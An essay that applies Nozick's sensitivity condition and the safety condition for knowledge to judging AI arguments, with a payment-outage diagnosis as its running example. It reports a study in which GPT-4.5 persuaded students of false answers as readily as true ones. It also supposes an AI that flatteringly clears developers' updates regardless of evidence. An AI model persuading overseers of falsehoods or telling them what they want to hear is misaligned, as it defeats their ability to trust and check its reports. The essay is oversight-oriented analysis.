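# Sensitivity and Safety Conditions on Knowledge as Tests of AI Arguments

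## Asking whether a false answer would have convinced you

Philosophers have proposed sensitivity and safety as conditions that separate knowing something from merely being right about it. In 1981, Robert Nozick defended the sensitivity condition, under which someone who knows a claim would not have believed it had it been false. Ernest Sosa, Timothy Williamson and Duncan Pritchard later defended the safety condition, under which someone who knows a claim could not easily have believed it falsely. Because both conditions concern situations that did not arise, they might also be used to grade the arguments that AI systems produce, although they were not designed for that.

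Here, the overseer is the person or model that reads an AI's argument and decides whether to accept its conclusion. The overseer often cannot check that conclusion directly, and may have consulted the AI for that reason. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) treat this position as increasingly common for users of large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. Users now receive arguments they could not have produced, such as multistep derivations and audits of long schedules, and reading such an argument does not settle whether to accept its claim. Asking the model to explain its answer helps less than one might expect, because the explanation need not describe how the model reached that answer. Zhang and colleagues cite a fact-checking experiment in which a model's explanations made people more efficient but also led them to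 accept convincing wrong answers.

### Convincing for reasons other than truth

A text can persuade a reader in ways that have little to do with whether its conclusion is true. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on persuasion by language models, describes several. Models learn from hundreds of billions of words, some of them written to persuade, and can pick up the rhetoric along with the facts. Developers can reward a model for persuasive output, and a model trained this way may learn to exploit gaps in a reader's vigilance. A model can also fit its message to a reader's beliefs or writing style, and it can state falsehoods fluently without being told to.

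Jones and Bergen separate rational persuasion, which works openly through reason and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. They concede that there may often be no bright line between the two, and give the selective use of facts as an example. An argument that selects facts can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, so an overseer will not necessarily find the problem by reading it more carefully.

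In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI could persuade people of false answers as well as true ones. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered thirty two-choice questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic. Each student then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the researchers had instructed to argue for an assigned answer. The instructions warned students that the model might be wrong. In the last of the five conversations, the model always argued against the student's original answer. It won the student over 82% of the time when it defended a false answer and 76% when it defended a true one, a difference that chance could easily produce. The students' average confidence on these questions rose from 21% to 76%, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

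These figures are extreme partly because the researchers chose questions for the last conversation on which the student had felt least sure. In the opening conversation, which covered questions that students had answered confidently, the model did better with true answers than with false ones (81% against 61%), though that gap also fell short of statistical significance. Truth may well help a persuader in some conditions. But in the last conversations, as far as we can tell from a sample of this size, the fact that the model had persuaded a student of an answer was almost no evidence that the answer was true.

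The students at least found out the right answer after each conversation, which overseers often do not. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask language models about things they do not already know, that the consequences of financial or career advice arrive late, and that many other factors affect how a decision turns out. Some historical and political questions are never decisively answered. An overseer therefore cannot count on finding out later which arguments deserved belief.

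The overseer can ask whether the same method would have convinced them if the answer had been false. If it would have, their conviction is no reason to think the answer true, since they would have been convinced either way. Otherwise, their conviction is some evidence for the answer.

For some checks, you can calculate how likely a false answer is to pass. Zhang and colleagues describe an organizer who wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts, as a language model claims. The organizer picks one of the schedule's requirements at random, with equal probability, and compares it with fixed records. If the schedule has J requirements and at least one conflict, this check exposes a conflict with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model writes in its defence. With fifty requirements and a single conflict, the schedule would pass one such check 49 times in 50. Passing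 is therefore weak evidence, but the organizer can calculate how weak, which they can't do for a fluent paragraph assuring them that there are no conflicts.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, applies a similar test to what language models write about themselves, such as a denial that they are conscious. On Šekrst's account, such a statement is evidence only if it depends on the state it reports, so that a different state would have produced a different report. In two families of small open models, Šekrst found that the stock denial was almost absent from the general text used in initial training but common in the curated dialogues that developers later used to shape the assistant. The models' answers also changed with the framing of the question. Šekrst concludes only that nobody has shown that the denials depend on an inner state, not that they are false or that no such dependence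 exists. Until someone shows it, neither a trained denial nor a trained affirmation is useful as evidence, even if it is true.

### An outage and an update

Suppose an online shop's payment service fails at three in the morning, a few hours after the company released a software update. An AI reads the servers' activity logs and argues that the update was not to blame. It cites entries showing that a database was already short of disk space before the update, and it explains step by step how a full disk would have brought down payments. The argument persuades the engineer on duty of the claim *p*, that the update did not cause the outage, so she leaves the update in place. If *p* is false, the update did cause the outage, and the shop will probably go down again.

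The case resembles work researchers already give language models. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested six models on diagnosing faults in cloud systems, where many small programs on many machines depend on one another. One fault can set off failures elsewhere, so the symptoms may appear far from the cause, and the volume of logs and measurements can overwhelm human operators. Across 48,000 simulated runs, they catalogued sixteen common kinds of reasoning failure.

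The engineer's ignorance is realistic too. *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) tests such diagnoses with incident reports published after the event from five cloud systems, including Microsoft Azure and GitHub. To recreate what people knew when an incident began, Tran and colleagues removed any sentence in the summaries that gave away the cause. The engineer at the shop has similarly limited information. A full report may come later, but she has to decide before then, and under pressure. Tran and colleagues cite a figure of up to $100 million in lost revenue for one hour of Amazon downtime during peak sales.

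### Right by luck

Suppose that *p* is true and the update did not cause the outage. The engineer then believes the truth because of a detailed argument, but she may still have been lucky. Perhaps this AI blames something other than the update after every outage, because the people who rated its answers in training preferred to hear that their own releases were sound. This time its answer happened to be true.

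Philosophers have long refused to call that sort of success knowledge. In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates rejects the idea that knowledge is just true belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* describes his counterexample, in which a lawyer uses sophistry to persuade a jury of something that happens to be true, but the jury still does not know it. Bertrand Russell gave a well-known modern example in 1948. Someone looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly believes it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier.

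A true belief backed by good reasons can still fall short of knowledge. Most epistemologists thought otherwise until 1963, when Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples. In one of them, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells it, Smith hears the boss say that Nelson will get a job and sees that Nelson has ten coins in her pocket. Smith infers that the person who will get the job has ten coins in her pocket. But the boss misspoke. Smith will get the job, and by chance she also has ten coins in her pocket. Her belief is true and she has good reasons for it, but only coincidence connects those reasons with the truth. The engineer's reasons could be like that, since the database really was short of disk space but the shortage may have had nothing to do with the outage.

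Some philosophers responded by demanding better reasons. Nozick, and later the defenders of safety, instead added conditions on what would have happened to the belief if things had been different. Both conditions are meant to exclude beliefs that are true by luck.

An engineer with a broken payment service may not care whether her belief counts as knowledge. If *p* is true, leaving the update in place was the right decision, however she arrived at it. But a lucky true belief and a false one look the same to her, just as the stopped clock looks the same at noon and at four. She cannot check directly whether *p* is true, but she can examine how she came to believe it. She will also consult the same AI after the next outage, when she may not be lucky. This reason for borrowing the two conditions is inferred from the theories of knowledge and is not part of them. It holds even if, as a few epistemologists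 now think, some lucky beliefs count as knowledge.

### Possible worlds and closeness

Philosophers use possible worlds to say exactly what would or could have happened. A possible world is a complete way things could have been. In one, the shop never released its update, in another the engineer slept through the alarm, and in a third there is no internet. The actual world is the one we live in.

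Some worlds are closer to the actual one than others, meaning that they differ from it less. In Pritchard's example, a sniper shoots at you and misses. If the bullet misses by a centimetre rather than a metre, the world in which it kills you is closer, and you are luckier to survive. Nobody has an exact measure of closeness. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge*, Williamson accepts that the notion is vague because knowledge itself is vague.

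A counterfactual is a statement about what would be true if something else were true, such as "if the update had caused the outage, the engineer would still have believed that it did not." Under the standard rule, which David Lewis gave in 1973, a counterfactual is true, roughly, if its second part holds in the closest worlds where its first part holds. In the closest worlds where the update caused the outage, the shop, the engineer and the AI are as they actually are, and the update contains, say, one faulty setting. Worlds in which an intruder forged the logs overnight are much further away, so they do not count under Lewis's rule.

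If the setting were faulty, it might leave error messages that the AI would find and report, and the engineer would never come to believe *p*. Or the database might be short of disk space in that case too, and the AI would build the same argument from the same entries, so the engineer would believe *p* as firmly as she actually does. Which would happen depends on the AI, the logs and the engineer's habits. She cannot find out by rereading the argument, because in the second case it would be word for word the same.

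The belief formed by looking at Russell's stopped clock fails both conditions. It isn't sensitive, because if it had not been noon when the person looked, the clock would still have read noon and they would still have believed it. They could also easily have looked a few minutes earlier and formed a false belief, so the belief isn't safe either. The two conditions seem equivalent because each is the contrapositive of the other, but a counterfactual can be true when its contrapositive is false. In Lewis's example, it may be true that if Boris had gone to the party, Olga would still have gone, and false that if Olga had stayed away, Boris would have stayed away too, since he might have been avoiding her.

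Sensitivity and safety concern how a belief, rather than an argument, relates to the truth, given the method, M, by which the believer came to hold it. M has to stay the same across the possible worlds being compared, so applying the conditions to AI arguments requires deciding what M is. The engineer's method might be accepting whatever this AI argues about outages, or accepting it only after looking up the log entries it cites, and whether the belief passes may depend on which description is used.

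Nozick's condition depends on the nearest possible worlds in which the claim is false, however different they are from the actual world, while the safety condition depends only on worlds close to the actual one. Their defenders therefore disagree about claims that would be false only in a very different world, and about whether someone who knows a claim also knows whatever she correctly deduces from it. They also disagree about mathematical truths, which are true in every possible world.

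## The sensitivity condition and its strongest case

In response to Gettier's counterexamples, philosophers looked for a better link between a belief and the fact it concerns. In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that someone knows a fact only if that fact helped cause their belief in it. Within a decade Fred Dretske and Goldman had turned to counterfactuals instead, and Nozick arrived at a similar view largely on his own.

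In 1971, Dretske introduced the idea of a conclusive reason. On his account, if someone knows P on the basis of a reason R, then R "would not be the case unless P were the case", as quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Fred Dretske*. An error message is a conclusive reason to blame a faulty setting if the message would not have appeared without the fault.

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, tied knowledge to the ability to tell one state of affairs from another. In his example, Henry is driving through the countryside and correctly identifies a barn. Unknown to him, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. The barn caused his belief, so on the causal theory he knows that it is a barn. But he would also have taken a facade for a barn. Goldman concluded that Henry does not know, because he cannot distinguish the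 barn from a relevant alternative. Few people would deny that Henry knows if the only facades were in Sweden, but Goldman gave no rule for deciding which alternatives are relevant.

According to Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement of his 1981 book *Philosophical Explanations*, an alternative is relevant if it would or might obtain if p were false. In Henry's district, if the object he saw had not been a barn, it might well have been a facade. Where there are no facades, it would have been something else, such as a silo, and Henry would not have taken it for a barn.

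### Nozick's four conditions

Put in terms of the overseer, Nozick's analysis is that she knows p by method M if and only if:

1. p is true.
2. She believes p by M.
3. If p were false and she used M to decide whether p, she would not believe p by M (¬p □→ she does not believe p by M).
4. If p were true and she used M to decide whether p, she would believe p by M (p □→ she believes p by M).

"A □→ B" means "if A were true, B would be true". Nozick called the third condition variation and the fourth adherence, and said that a belief meeting both *tracks* the truth. He used "sensitivity" for the pair, but philosophers now usually mean only the third. He included the method in these conditions because of cases such as a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well, but whose family would have told her he was well even if he were ill.

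Nozick did not require the overseer to be able to defend her belief. As *Saving Sensitivity* points out, he held that a belief meeting conditions 3 and 4 is thereby justified, which Saul Kripke disputed. If Nozick is right, the engineer at the online shop could know that the update was harmless without following the AI's explanation of how a full disk stops payments, as long as her belief tracked the truth.

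Nozick reads the fourth condition as requiring her to believe p in the other close worlds where p is true, as well as in the actual one. Under Lewis's rule, the condition would be redundant. If p is true, the closest world where p is true is the actual one, so her believing p there is enough to make the conditional true.

Nozick needs his fourth condition, that the person would believe the claim if it were true, to handle a case in which scientists stimulate the brain of a man floating in a tank to give him whatever beliefs they choose. Suppose they choose the belief that he is floating in a tank. His being in the tank is part of what causes the belief, and the belief meets condition 3, since he would not have it if he were not in the tank. But the scientists could easily have made him believe that he was somewhere else, so in many close worlds he is in the tank and does not believe it. Nozick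 concludes that the man does not know he is in the tank.

Nozick takes a second, more realistic case from Gilbert Harman. Someone kills a dictator, and the newspapers report it in their first edition. Then all the country's media falsely deny the story, and everyone who hears the denial either believes it or no longer knows what to think. One person happens not to hear the denial and still believes the truth. She would have given up her belief if she had heard the denial, so her belief does not meet condition 4.

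### The two conditionals after an outage

Suppose again that p is true and the update did not cause the outage. Whether the engineer's belief meets condition 3 depends, as before, on whether a faulty update would have left error messages for the AI to report. If it might have left none, the condition fails, even if it might also have left some. Nozick says explicitly that "she would not believe p" is false if she *might* believe it.

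To check condition 4, we look at close worlds in which the update is again not at fault. Perhaps the AI, given the same logs, usually answers that it cannot rule the update out, and it cleared the update this time only because of randomness in how it generates text. Then she would usually not have received the true answer, and would have removed a sound update needlessly. Harman's case also has a counterpart here, in which a colleague sends her a confident but mistaken message blaming the update and she happens not to open it.

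An overseer who accepted no AI arguments would never accept a false conclusion, but she would miss every true one. Her policy violates adherence, though it is less clear that knowledge requires adherence. In *The resilience of sensitivity*, their introduction to a 2012 collection, Becker and Black note that philosophers have discussed adherence much less than variation, and that Steven Luper argues in the volume that a method can yield knowledge even if it produces false negatives. Luper's view seems right for AI arguments. If an AI clears an update only when it has excellent evidence, its failure to clear some innocent updates makes it less useful, but is no reason to distrust it when it does clear one.

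### Why the condition appeals

Nozick's condition 3 explains why many kinds of lucky belief fall short of knowledge. In his version of a Gettier case, two people are in his office, and he has strong evidence that the first owns a Ford. The first does not own one, but the second, a stranger, does. Nozick therefore believes truly, and with good reason, that someone in his office owns a Ford. If nobody there had owned one, he would still have believed it, because his evidence concerned the wrong person. Henry's belief about the barn also fails condition 3, although nothing is wrong with his evidence and he has made no false inference.

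Becker and Black find the sensitivity condition attractive because they think knowing p involves being able to distinguish the situation in which p is true from the one that would exist if p were false. They concede that critics have attacked the condition "from almost every angle" for thirty years, but they still find its plausibility undeniable.

The sensitivity condition also explains why scepticism is hard to shake. Nozick says people feel that they cannot know they are not in a tank because they would believe the same things if they were in one. He agrees with the sceptic that they cannot know this, but holds that they still have ordinary knowledge. To do so he denies closure, the principle that someone who knows a claim also knows what she deduces from it.

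In the same discussion, Nozick considers a philosopher who argues that we could not be in such a tank. He replies that the scientists could feed the man in the tank that very argument, along with the feeling that it was cogent. The man would be as convinced as the philosopher. Nozick was not writing about AI, but an overseer has the same reason to be wary of her reaction to a well-written argument.

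Condition 3 does not support every suspicion, however. The engineer can know that the update was harmless even though some AI could fabricate a flawless log analysis, just as she can know it despite the remote possibility of forged logs. Whether she meets the condition depends on how the AI she consulted would have behaved if this update had been at fault.

That also separates Nozick's condition from Dretske's. Dretske himself stressed that the two can give different verdicts, according to *Sensitivity*, a chapter of the book *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*. If the update had been at fault, for example, the AI might have blamed the network instead of disk space, just as persuasively. The text the engineer read would then not have existed, so by Dretske's formula it is a conclusive reason for p. Yet she would still have believed p. A grader should therefore ask not only whether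 the AI could have written this particular argument for a false answer, but also whether it could have written a different persuasive one.

The same chapter describes a belief that meets all four of Nozick's conditions without being knowledge. You have a headache, and from that alone you believe "I have a headache and I have all my limbs". The easiest way for this to be false is for you to have no headache, and then you would not believe it. Your belief is therefore sensitive, although a headache is no evidence about limbs. The chapter's remedy is to require that your belief in each half be sensitive. An AI's report could pass a sensitivity test in the same way by joining a well-supported claim to an unsupported one that is unlikely to be false, so a grader would do well to test each claim separately.

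### The rubbish chute

The main objection is that sensitivity rules out much of what people know by induction, that is, by reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. The standard example comes from Sosa's *How to Defeat Opposition to Moore* (1999). In Melchior's (2021) version, Ernie drops a bag of rubbish down the chute of his high-rise building. Later, walking along the street, he comes to believe that the bag is in the basement. In other versions, the chute has never failed and is well maintained, and Ernie knows this. The bag is in the basement, and most people would say that Ernie knows it is.

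If the bag were not in the basement, it would presumably have snagged on the way down, since Ernie did drop it. Ernie, out on the street, would have no sign of this. He would remember dropping the bag and know the chute's record, so he would still believe that the bag was in the basement. His belief is therefore not sensitive, and on Nozick's analysis he does not know that the bag is in the basement.

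Jonathan Vogel has pressed the same objection since the 1980s. In one of his cases, sixty golfers are about to play a difficult hole called the Heartbreaker, and you believe that they will not all make a hole-in-one. You surely know this. But you would believe it even if all sixty were going to make one, because nothing you could observe before the first shot would be different. In another case, a rookie police officer tries to disarm a mugger by firing a bullet down the barrel of the mugger's gun. His experienced partner, who cannot see the result, correctly believes that he missed. She would have believed this even if the shot had gone in.

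A bag might snag on an ordinary day, but sixty holes-in-one in a row would be close to a miracle. It seems odd that whether you know something in this world should depend on what you would believe in a world so unlike it. Becker and Black report that Vogel and John Greco both attribute the problem to this feature of the sensitivity condition.

*Sensitivity Principle in Epistemology* (Melchior 2020), a survey of the literature, reports that the most common response to the problem of induction and the loss of closure was to replace sensitivity with safety. Other philosophers tried to repair sensitivity.

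### Attempts to repair it

Keith DeRose's repair of the sensitivity condition began with a different problem. You know that you are not an intelligent dog who always wrongly believes that he has hands, but if you were such a dog, you would still believe that you were not. *In Defense of Sensitivity* (Black and Murphy 2007) reconstructs DeRose's suggestion as follows. An insensitive belief can still be knowledge when, if it were false, something else you know would be false too, and the supposition that it is false does not explain how you came to be wrong about that other thing. Here the other thing is that you have hands, and the story about the dog includes a mistake about hands but does not explain it.

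Black and Murphy found a counterexample to DeRose's condition. You know that you are not a handless creature whose unreliable and undetectable sonar makes it believe that it has hands. But this hypothesis explains how you could falsely believe that you have hands, so by DeRose's condition you would not know that the hypothesis is false. Black and Murphy therefore require that the explanation involve the method you actually use. You believe that you have hands because you see them, and a fault in some creature's sonar does not explain how sight could mislead you. Their version also handles a case of Goldman's, in which Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. Oscar would also take a wolf for a dog, so his belief is insensitive. But he would not take a wolf for a dachshund, so he knows that he is looking at a dachshund and can know from this that it is a dog.

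*On Mentioning Belief-Formation Methods in Sensitivity Subjunctives* (Zhao, 2025) argues that this repair does not help Ernie. The repair works for a belief that follows logically from something the believer knows, as "my car has not been stolen" follows from "my car is in the parking lot". Ernie knows that the chute is well maintained and that every earlier bag arrived, but it does not follow logically that this bag did.

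Kelly Becker and Sherrilyn Roush accept that Ernie does not know that the bag is in the basement, only that it very likely is. Zhao objects that people take themselves to know that the sun will rise tomorrow, not merely that it very likely will. Zhao may be right about how people use the word "know", but an overseer can adopt Becker and Roush's view either way, because she often needs only a well-founded probability to act.

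Other philosophers dispute Sosa's choice of world. They say a snag is a remote possibility if the chute is so reliable. The closest world in which the bag is not in the basement may be one where Ernie was busy and never dropped it, or where a sign told him the chute was closed. In those worlds he does not believe the bag is in the basement, so his belief is sensitive after all.

Zhao replies that this works only on one reading of condition 3, and that each reading fails somewhere. On the first reading, we consider the closest world where p is false *and the person uses M*. Ernie's method includes seeing the bag go down the chute, so in that world he drops the bag and it snags. He would still believe p, so his belief is insensitive, and inductive knowledge is lost. On the second reading, we consider the closest world where p is false, whatever the person does there, and check only that she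 does not believe p *by M*. Ernie now passes, but so do people who should not. Zhao describes a grandmother whose eyesight is so poor that she would take a sick grandson for a healthy one. She sees him when he is well. If he were ill, her family would reassure her, so she would believe that he was well on their word and not by sight. Her belief therefore passes, although she cannot tell by sight whether he is well. Without her family's reassurance it would fail, even though her eyesight would be the same.

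A defender of the second reading might reply that sensitivity is only one requirement for knowledge and that the grandmother fails another. Zhao answers that sensitivity was supposed to exclude luck, and that if it cannot do so here, its defenders lose much of their reason for holding it. Melchior instead replies that some inductive beliefs pass even on the first reading, given Nozick's separate account of knowledge by inference. Zhao mentions this reply only in a note and considers Nozick's account mistaken, but does not argue the point, so this defence remains open.

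### A good forecast that fails

The choice between the two readings matters for grading AI arguments. Suppose the shop has monitoring software that removes any update it catches breaking payments, and the engineer consults the AI only if the software finds nothing. If the update had been at fault, the software would have removed it and she would never have asked. On the second reading her belief is therefore sensitive, even if the AI clears every update it is asked about, and the AI would get credit for the monitoring software's work. Grading the AI requires the first reading, which supposes that p is false and that she asks the AI anyway. On that reading, a strict grader rejects good forecasts.

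Suppose that, after the outage, the engineer asks the AI whether the payment database's disk will fail in the next month. The shop has run 400 disks of this model for three years, replacing each one that failed. Over those 14,400 months of use, 12 disks failed, or one every 1,200 months. The AI cites these figures and concludes that the disk will not fail. The engineer believes it, and a month later the disk is still running.

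If the disk had been going to fail, the cause might have been a tiny flaw that had not yet produced any symptoms. In that case the shop's records would have been the same on the day she asked, so the AI would have made the same forecast and she would have believed it. Her belief is therefore not sensitive, and a grader who required sensitivity would reject the argument even if only one disk in a million failed. The grader would also reject another AI that predicts that every disk will survive without looking at any records, and so could not tell the careful forecaster from the careless one.

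Becker and Roush's view suggests a way around this, although they did not propose it for AI. The grader can apply the condition to the claim that about one disk in 1,200 fails each month. If the true rate had been one in 20, the records would have contained roughly 720 failures. The condition then distinguishes the first AI, which would have counted them and reported a different rate, from the second, which would have given the same reassurance.

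The engineer still has to infer something about her own disk from the rate, and the test does not cover that inference, which depends on her disk being like the others. If her disk came from a bad batch delivered last week, the three-year record would look the same, so she would have to check for that separately.

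## The safety condition and its strongest case

Even a careful disk forecast fails the sensitivity condition. In 1999, Sosa proposed reversing the condition and requiring that p would be true if the overseer believed it. Williamson and Pritchard defended related conditions, and philosophers call all of them safety conditions.

### Three versions

The overseer's belief in p by method M is safe if:

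1. according to Sosa, p would be true if she believed it by M (she believes p by M □→ p);
2. according to Williamson, she could not easily have been wrong in a similar case;
3. according to Pritchard, p is true in nearly all close worlds where she believes it by M, and in all of the very closest.

Under Lewis's rule, every true belief would satisfy Sosa's formula, so the formula needs the same adjustment that Nozick made to adherence. With that adjustment, Sosa requires p to be true in every close world where the subject believes it by M. A single false belief in one of those worlds makes her actual belief unsafe.

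Pritchard is more lenient because he starts from an account of luck. He says an event is lucky if it happens in the actual world but not in a wide class of nearby worlds that start from the same conditions. Since luck comes in degrees, he gives the nearest worlds the most weight. An error in one of the nearest worlds rules out knowledge, but a few errors in slightly more distant worlds do not.

Williamson tolerates no errors in close worlds, including errors the overseer would make by a similar method or about a similar claim. Extending safety to other claims is called global safety. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this strictness with his example of someone who looks at a tree and judges its height to the inch. Even if she is right, she doesn't know the height, because she can't tell that tree by eye from one an inch taller and could easily have made the same judgement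 about the taller one. For the same reason, an AI's estimate that a shop lost exactly 4,312 orders in an outage is harder to believe safely than an estimate of about 4,000.

None of the three versions counts worlds in which the overseer fails to believe p. Someone who sees a car coming can safely believe that it is coming, even if she might easily have been looking at a squirrel instead. Safety therefore does not include adherence, and an overseer who would have missed many true conclusions can still safely believe this one.

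### Why safety is not sensitivity restated

The two conditions are contrapositives, but, as with Boris and Olga, one can hold while the other fails.

As Nozick accepted, your belief that you are not floating in a tank is not sensitive. But if you could not easily have ended up in a tank, the belief is safe, because there is no close world in which you hold it falsely.

A belief can also be sensitive without being safe, as in a case of Goldman's. Mary takes her temperature with an unreliable thermometer, which happens to read 38°C correctly, and she believes the reading. In the nearest world where her temperature is not 38°C, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But in another close world her son leaves her alone and she believes a false reading, so her actual belief is not safe.

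The engineer at the online shop could be in Mary's position. Suppose that, if the update had caused the outage, her connection to the AI would have dropped before it finished its answer, so she would not have believed that the update was harmless. A grader who tried only that false case would pass the AI, although it would have misled her in other false cases where the connection held. This inference from Goldman's example suggests that a grader should try many false cases that differ in small ways.

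### What safety allows people to know

Safety allows much of the inductive knowledge that sensitivity rules out. Ernie can know that his rubbish is in the basement, provided that it could not easily have snagged in the chute. You can also know that the sixty golfers will not all make a hole-in-one, because there is no close world in which they all do.

Safety also allows people to know that sceptical hypotheses are false, so its defenders can keep closure, which Nozick gave up. If you safely believe that you have hands, there is no close world in which you form that belief by the same method but are a handless brain deceived by scientists. Your belief that you are not such a brain is then safe too.

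Defenders of safety discount the world with the tank in several ways. Pritchard holds that someone in the tank uses a different method, since she receives images of hands instead of seeing hands. Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows. The person in the tank knows much less than you do, so her situation is not similar enough to yours to matter. Sosa sometimes says simply that such worlds are too far away.

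The safety condition is useful for judging AI arguments because every such argument rests on assumptions that nobody will check. For example, the engineer assumes that no intruder forged the server logs overnight. Her assumption is not sensitive, because she would have made it even if a good enough forger had been at work. It can still be safe if forgery was not a real danger that night. If the shop had already caught an intruder that week, her assumption would be unsafe.

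Juan Comesaña presents his Halloween party case as an example of knowledge without safety. The chapter *Safety*, in the same open-access book as *Sensitivity*, discusses the case.

### Lottery tickets

Suppose Suzy buys a lottery ticket, concludes from the odds that it will lose, and turns out to be right. Most people say that she did not know it would lose, even if the draw had already taken place when she formed her belief. Yet if she reads the losing result in a newspaper, they say that she knows, although newspapers misprint numbers more often than any given ticket wins. The more probable belief seems to be the one that is not knowledge.

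Pritchard explains the difference by separating closeness from probability. For Suzy's ticket to win, only a few balls need to fall differently. For the newspaper to print the wrong result, an error has to get past several people whose job is to catch it. The world where her ticket wins is therefore closer, though less probable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a technical glitch in the typesetting machine might require less change than seven balls falling into the right slots. If so, Pritchard's account implies that nobody gains knowledge from newspapers.

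Closure is also a difficulty. Suzy seems to know that she cannot afford a house this year, which implies that her ticket will not win the jackpot. If she knows the first, she should be able to know the second by deducing it. Pritchard replies that while she holds a ticket for a coming draw, she knows neither.

Williamson (2009) claims in *Probability and Danger* that safety is "modal, not probabilistic, in structure". He supports this with the ordinary use of the word "safe". If someone was shot, they were not safe from being shot. If someone is safe from being shot by X, by Y, by Z and by anyone else, they are safe from being shot. Neither inference holds if "safe" means "at small risk", since people at small risk are sometimes shot, and many small risks can add up to a large one. Both hold if being safe from something means that it happens in no close world.

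Williamson concludes that a claim can be improbable and still be known. Suppose you use the name "Lucky" for whichever ticket will in fact win. You then know in advance that Lucky will win, although its chance is as small as any other ticket's. He still denies that Suzy can know her ticket will lose just by thinking about the odds, but he is open to her knowing it by deducing it from other things she knows about the future.

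The disk forecast is more like Suzy's belief than it first appears. A failing disk may differ from a sound one only by a tiny flaw, so by Pritchard's reasoning the world in which this disk fails is very close, and the engineer's belief that it will survive is not safe. Williamson might disagree, because he allows that an event that goes against a trend can make a world less close. Neither of them discusses disks, so these verdicts are inferences, but they suggest that the forecast, which fails the sensitivity condition, does not clearly meet the safety condition either.

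If the AI had read the disk's own error counters, the engineer's belief would be more like one based on a newspaper report. But an engineer choosing between the two kinds of evidence should prefer the one that is wrong less often, regardless of which one philosophers would say gives knowledge.

### Who decides what is close?

Williamson thinks that whether two cases are similar enough depends partly on whether we are inclined to say that the person knows. He writes that someone who tried to settle the matter from a general understanding of safety alone "would very likely get it wrong". He therefore does not offer safety as a procedure for finding out what people know.

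This seriously limits safety's use as a test. Suppose the AI might have convinced the engineer of a falsehood if the fault had been slightly different. On Williamson's view, to decide whether that world is close, the grader may already need to have judged whether the engineer knows that the update was harmless, which is what the grader was trying to find out.

John Hawthorne has examined several attempts to define closeness without mentioning knowledge, as 3:16 AM's *A Landscape of Tensions* reports. If closeness means objective chance, beliefs about the past are trivially safe, because the past can no longer change, while beliefs about the future are almost all unsafe. If it means ordinary danger, a problem arises when someone believes she is safe from a lion that, unknown to her, is glued to the floor. She is right and in no danger, yet her belief seems to be a poor one. If it means overall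 similarity, the problem is that tiny changes to particles can have very different results. Hawthorne suggests thinking of safety as a model, like those economists use, that captures the structure of knowledge without being exactly true of it.

Pritchard, unlike Williamson, offers a safety condition that does not presuppose knowledge. A grader can also avoid the circularity by stipulating which cases count as close. For the engineer's AI, these might be all the shop's outages in the past two years, including those that updates caused. The results would show how often the AI would have misled the engineer in cases the shop has good reason to care about, but they would no longer settle whether she knows anything.

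An AI system that always gives the same answer to the same input might still easily have answered differently, because its input could easily have been different. Williamson illustrates the general point with a ball balanced on the tip of a cone. Even if the laws of physics determine everything that happens, the ball is not safe from falling, because its initial conditions could easily have been slightly different. Running a deterministic AI a hundred times on the same logs therefore doesn't test safety, and the grader has to change the logs or the question instead.

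### Safe beliefs and safe believers

Piller (2019), in *Beware of Safety*, argues that epistemologists have confused the safety of a belief with the safety of a believer. A belief is safely true if it remains true in the close worlds where the person holds it, whereas a believer is safe from error if she would easily get the right answer, whatever it turned out to be. Piller thinks only the believer's safety matters to someone who wants to find something out.

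In Piller's main example, he wakes on the morning of his wedding, which starts at nine, and sees on his watch that it is ten to nine. He badly wants to know the time, and shouts to a passer-by to check. But he does not want his belief to be true, and he wants even less for it to be true in all the nearby worlds. Piller concludes that a concern for safe belief is not a concern for truth. We can want our beliefs to fit the world without wanting the world to fit our beliefs.

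This argument seems weaker than his distinction. A man who wants to know the time can want a method that would not easily give him a false belief, even if he doesn't want it to be any particular time. The safety of his belief then matters as a sign that the method is good, even though he would prefer the belief to be false.

Piller's second example is a stronger objection. He imagines a brother who notices insults only when someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever the brother believes that someone has insulted him, he is right, and he could not easily have been wrong. But he misses every subtle insult, so he is not safe from error about insults. The safety of his belief that he *was* insulted depends only on worlds where he holds that belief, and he makes all his mistakes in worlds where he doesn't.

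A defender of safety can reply that the brother's other beliefs are unsafe. When he believes that a remark was harmless, he could easily be wrong, so that belief fails the safety condition. Graders should therefore examine both kinds of verdict. An AI is like the brother if it blames an update only when the evidence is overwhelming and otherwise tells the engineer that the update was harmless. Its accusations can be safe to believe even though its reassurances are not.

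Piller proposes asking instead whether a person is "reasonably sensitive" to a distinction. He counts getting it right in the close worlds as enough, even if p is true in all of them, so this is not Nozick's condition. How good the person needs to be depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. For the shop, removing a sound update may waste an hour's work, while keeping a faulty one may bring payments down again, so the engineer should demand more of an argument for keeping the update than of one for removing it.

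### Safety and machine learning

Philosophers have applied safety to beliefs people form by relying on AI. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, begins with a system that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers took images of infected and uninfected patients from different collections, and the system partly learned to tell the collections apart, using features such as the space above the patient's shoulders. Such a system can score very well and be fairly accurate in practice. Vandenburgh argues that a hospital should still not trust it, because trusting an algorithm requires being in a position to *know* that its outputs are correct, and knowledge requires safety.

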